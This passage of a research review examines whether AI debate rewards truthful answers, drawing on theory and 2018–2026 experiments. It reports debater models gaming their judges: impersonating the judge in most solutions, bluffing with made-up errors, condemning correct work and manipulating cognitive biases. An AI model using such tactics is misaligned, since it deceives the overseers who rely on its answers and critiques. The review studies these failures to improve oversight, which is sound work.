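Adding a second turn makes the answer worse. After that, the side arguing for "yes" has only irrelevant facts left, and the answer moves towards the truth.

Debaters can also waste each other's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe a question with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Neither affects the judge at first, but once a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the honest one must spend a turn revealing the fix. If the question has five such problems and each fix has four parts, the honest debater may need 20 turns to answer the dishonest debater's five.

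Fewer turns are enough when most facts have little effect on the answer. Kovařík and Carey also consider a case where debaters reveal facts one binary digit at a time, and each fact can change the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the first fact can change the answer by at most 1/2, either debater can use 21 turns to bring the judge within 1/16 of the truth.

A judge might also learn from how much evidence each debater has to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study judges who announce a rule for picking the winner before the debate. In their example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity, and two economists argue opposite sides. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician has time to check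 only four examples from each. Both economists can find four, so the politician can't learn which side has more support just by checking them.

The politician can instead publish a random ranking of every possible set of four examples and favour whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the one with eight can choose from 70, so the economist with eight wins about 0.2% of the time. If Alice could choose her side under this rule, she would choose the one with more examples. The rule suits a question about which side has more examples, but it could pick the wrong answer if one decisive fact outweighed many weak ones.

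Letting debaters make broad claims, instead of only revealing facts, can also shorten debates. Kovařík and Carey expected this to help, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much the judge then has to read. For a yes-or-no question, Alice writes out every step, as in doubly-efficient debate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads only the number of that step, its result and its two inputs, which takes about log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation with *s* steps.

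Alice needs 1,023 steps, each combining two values, to decide whether 1,024 features are all present, but the judge reads only about 13 bits. In a feature debate, she might have to reveal all 1,024 features. Only the judge saves time, since Alice still has to write out every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a wrong step if there is one.

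## Experiments on whether opening with the truth pays

To test the claim about openings directly, a researcher has to let Alice choose her own answer, reward her only for winning, and train her until she has learned which answers win. The researcher also has to know the true answers, to check whether she ends up giving them. Most such experiments with language models date from 2026. Most other studies assign the sides, so they measure how well true answers do in a debate but not whether a debater would open with one.

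### Training Alice against Bob

Kenton and colleagues ran the most thorough direct test, the Gemini experiment of August 2026. Alice reads a mathematics problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and writes a solution with a final answer. Bob then writes a short critique. A smaller Gemini model, which stays fixed throughout, votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. One model learns to play both roles without seeing the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure its progress.

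Two other versions of Alice were trained for comparison. The judge saw the first one's solutions without a critique, and the second one's reward was based directly on the answer key.

| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Shortfall from the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 4.7 points |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 77.3% | none |

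At her best, the Alice trained by debate gets a quarter of the problems wrong, but most of these errors have little to do with debate. Alice still misses nearly 23% of the problems when she is rewarded only for matching the answer key. Relying on the judge instead raises her error rate by 4.7 percentage points without Bob and 2.6 points with him.

These figures are the peak of each run, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so what happened after the peak is more informative. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice didn't use these tricks late in training, although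 she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Her accuracy stayed near its peak. So some false answers that fooled the judge when Bob was absent stopped earning reward once he could attack them.

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that honest debaters would forget how to catch lies and then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching saved versions of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob, and saw no clear ones. Alice improved over roughly the first 40% of training and Bob over the first 25%, and neither changed much afterward.

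The researchers also tried to make Alice lie by instructing her to give a wrong final answer. At first she complied, and sometimes revealed this by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training then brought her to about the same peak accuracy as an Alice without the instruction. This is close to what the claim about openings predicts, but it can't be attributed to Bob, because the same thing happened when the judge worked alone. An instruction in a prompt is also easier to overcome than a habit of lying learned in training.

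Bob has to find the error and persuade the judge, and persuading the judge was harder. In a separate test, the researchers used the answer key to train Bob on a fixed set of solutions, and he learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones accurately. When they instead rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy.

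An extra turn can partly make up for a poor judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Alice did worst with no critique, better with one, and best when she could also reply to it. With both the critique and her reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was with only the critique.

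### When Bob wins by bluffing

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on competition mathematics, in work that Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent with theirs. Alice proposed a solution and Bob criticised it. In a longer version, Alice could reply and Bob then spoke last. The judge was either a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model that was debating.

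Alice's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than having Alice argue alone but worse than using the answer key. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge could already classify almost every answer correctly.

Bob learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of finding errors. He condemned every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it was correct. In the longer version, he would call a solution correct in his first turn and then denounce it in his last, when Alice could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions, but Alice's accuracy kept rising.

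The argument about openings can explain this, because Alice compares only her own options. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's bluffing reduces these rates to 20% and 5%. Alice now loses most debates, but she still wins four times as often with a correct solution as with a wrong one. However, the gap between the two acceptance rates has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 15, so by the earlier bound for imperfect training, she could give four times as many false answers for the same loss of reward.

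If Bob's bluffs always work, Alice has no advantage in opening with a true answer. Kenton and colleagues came close to this in early runs without a word limit, where Bob won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. They now think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. When they used a weakened judge and told Bob to mislead it, he made up arithmetic errors and the judge believed him. Alice still reached roughly her usual peak accuracy, so his bluffs must have left her some advantage in being right.

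Wells and colleagues ran each method once and put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why the researchers had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words) to leave room for improvement.

Guan and Hou got less encouraging results with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. In *When Debate Fails*, they used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but report that the incentives were still misaligned.

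### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied these incentives without training a model. Its method approximates the value of each opening answer by backward induction on a sample of possible moves. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scores every pair. The researchers give each solution the score it gets when a critic picks a damaging critique, and then favour the solutions with the highest scores.

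Suppose a judge scores an incorrect program 0.9 and a correct one 0.8 before seeing any critique. Selecting the higher-scoring program then picks the incorrect one. If the best critiques lower the incorrect program's score to 0.3 and the correct program's to 0.7, selection picks the correct one.

The researchers can also vary how hard Alice tries to win. At the best-of-10 level, they draw ten solutions at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest score. This selects the top-scoring solution about 18% of the time and one from the bottom half about 0.1% of the time.

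Arcadia Alignment applied this to 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Without a critic, selecting harder on the programming questions raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy, so the judge was rewarding convincing mistakes. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and stopped harder selection from lowering it on the programming questions. Letting Alice reply to the critic helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving her extra time to think was more useful.

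Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference to Alice's accuracy, which suggests that an untrained Bob may be enough. Kenton and colleagues, however, concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice, because their preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone.

The two results may be compatible. Training can teach Alice a trick that she can use on every question, such as impersonating the judge, but choosing among 50 answers to one question doesn't. A fixed Bob may do well only until Alice learns what he misses. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that its samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

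Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic changes the reward for true and false answers when no model has been trained to win. On three of their five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, compared with letting the proposer argue alone, while the share of correct answers that the judge rejected stayed roughly the same. The advantage of true answers over false ones therefore grew by 7 to 10 points, even though the critic was free to agree with the proposer.

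In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the work far less often once it had a critique to summarise. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Irving and Askell had guessed in 2019 that such a threshold would exist for human judges.

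### Open debate in 2024

Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it already favours, by reusing debates they had run with assigned sides. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and treated the debater who had argued for the model's answer as having chosen that answer.

The model's choice was correct on 88% of questions about an article the judge couldn't see, 84% of questions with no hidden material, and 71% of questions that included images.

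Since the model didn't choose these answers in order to win, the more relevant result is how judges treated the wrong ones. When the model argued alone, judges found its right and wrong choices about equally convincing, so rewarding it for persuading them would reinforce its mistakes. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also became somewhat less likely to accept correct ones.

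This difference doesn't measure how much a debater gains by telling the truth on a given question. The model tends to be wrong on harder questions, so its right and wrong choices come from different sets of questions. To measure the gain, a researcher would have to compare opening with a true answer and opening with a false answer on the same question.

In the same study's assigned debates, Kenton and colleagues rated debaters with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their results against each other. Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer. But this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill, as it had in earlier work by Khan and colleagues. If it doesn't grow, making debaters more skilled won't by itself make honesty a more reliable way to win. The developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing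 for false answers and exaggerated the truth's advantage.

### Assigned sides and human judges

In the latest experiments with people, the truth had an advantage, but not a large one. In the study by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, and human judges then chose the true statement 57.6% of the time. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Hearing a single AI argue for one side and answer questions didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

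Combining judges made a larger difference. With a weighted vote among several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. If accuracy were the same when a debater could choose its side, the debater would win about 31 percentage points more often by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood, compared with about 15 points under a single judge.

Developers are likely to use AI models for most of the judging, and the results with AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues did not alter the models' prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. Unlike the human judges, the models didn't become significantly more accurate when they voted or deliberated in groups.

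These debaters had no practice at exploiting a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests what might happen if they did. Its 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by making them longer, adding technical jargon, using logical fallacies or repeating a claim the reader had seen early on. They kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

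The rewriting moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. A trick that helps true and false answers equally doesn't change which answer is the better opening if both debaters use it, but it can if only one does. For example, if the true answer would normally win 55% of debates, a shift of 8.6 points towards the false answer would reduce that to about 46%.

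Training can improve debaters even when they don't choose their sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first study to report that training models to win debates made an evaluator more accurate. Its debaters were assigned the wrong answer half the time, so they practiced defending both true and false answers but couldn't learn which to open with.

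### The physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people play the debaters and argue over questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that are easy to get wrong. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

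The researchers set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, even against the most devious opponent they could find. If honest debaters won only 60% of debates, a clever liar might still have a method that wins reliably, and the average would not show it.

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in up to 350 characters. The team hired judges through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but these workers tended to rush. The team also tried bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but they weren't reliable either.

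The dishonest debater often avoided the weak part of the argument. When asked a direct question, they could pretend not to understand it, complain that it was too vague, or reply with another question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive points. An honest debater could know exactly where the flaw was and still fail to keep the debate on it.

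Under the structured rules of 2019, each round was decided by a single disputed claim, so a debater could no longer win by changing the subject. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous wording. The team added cross-examination to counter this, but then encountered obfuscated arguments. By that stage the team had stopped comparing average success rates and was looking for ways to break each new set of rules, so its work provides more evidence about how a dishonest debater can win than about how often one does.

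### The digit experiment of 2018

The figures given earlier for Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits come from games in which the judge program saw four pixels. In a longer version, each player revealed three pixels, so the judge saw six. The table shows how often the player defending the true digit won.

| | Honest player moves first | Honest player moves second |
|---|---|---|
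| Liar commits to one false digit | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| Liar doesn't commit | 67.4% | 81.5% |

With commitment, the honest player won 88.9% of the time on average. The same judge identified only 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, so the players' choice of pixels added a lot of information.

The players chose their moves with a search program instead of learning from experience. To approximate optimal play, the program had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. For each picture, Irving and colleagues ran the game against all nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest player lost to at least one lie on 11% of the pictures, so the truth may not be the best opening on those pictures, even though its average win rate is high.

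The figures also give a rough estimate of what Alice should do if she could choose her digit and always moved first, and Bob chose his after seeing hers. This estimate assumes that the search found optimal play.

- On 87.4% of pictures, the true digit beats every lie Bob could reply with, so it is Alice's best opening.
- On 9.6%, some lie beats the true digit even though the liar moves first. Alice does best to open with that lie, unless another false digit beats it. The experiment can't settle this because one player always defended the truth.
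- On the remaining 3%, the player who moves second wins. Bob can beat the truth with a lie and any lie with the truth, so every opening is worth 0 and Alice has no reason to be honest.

The last two groups don't overlap because, as Irving and colleagues point out, a player who can win by moving first can also win by moving second.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues trace this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels with some ink in them. To prove that a 5 isn't an 8, the honest player needs to show an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rule didn't allow. Letting players reveal empty pixels might therefore make honesty the better opening on many of the pictures where the true answer lost.
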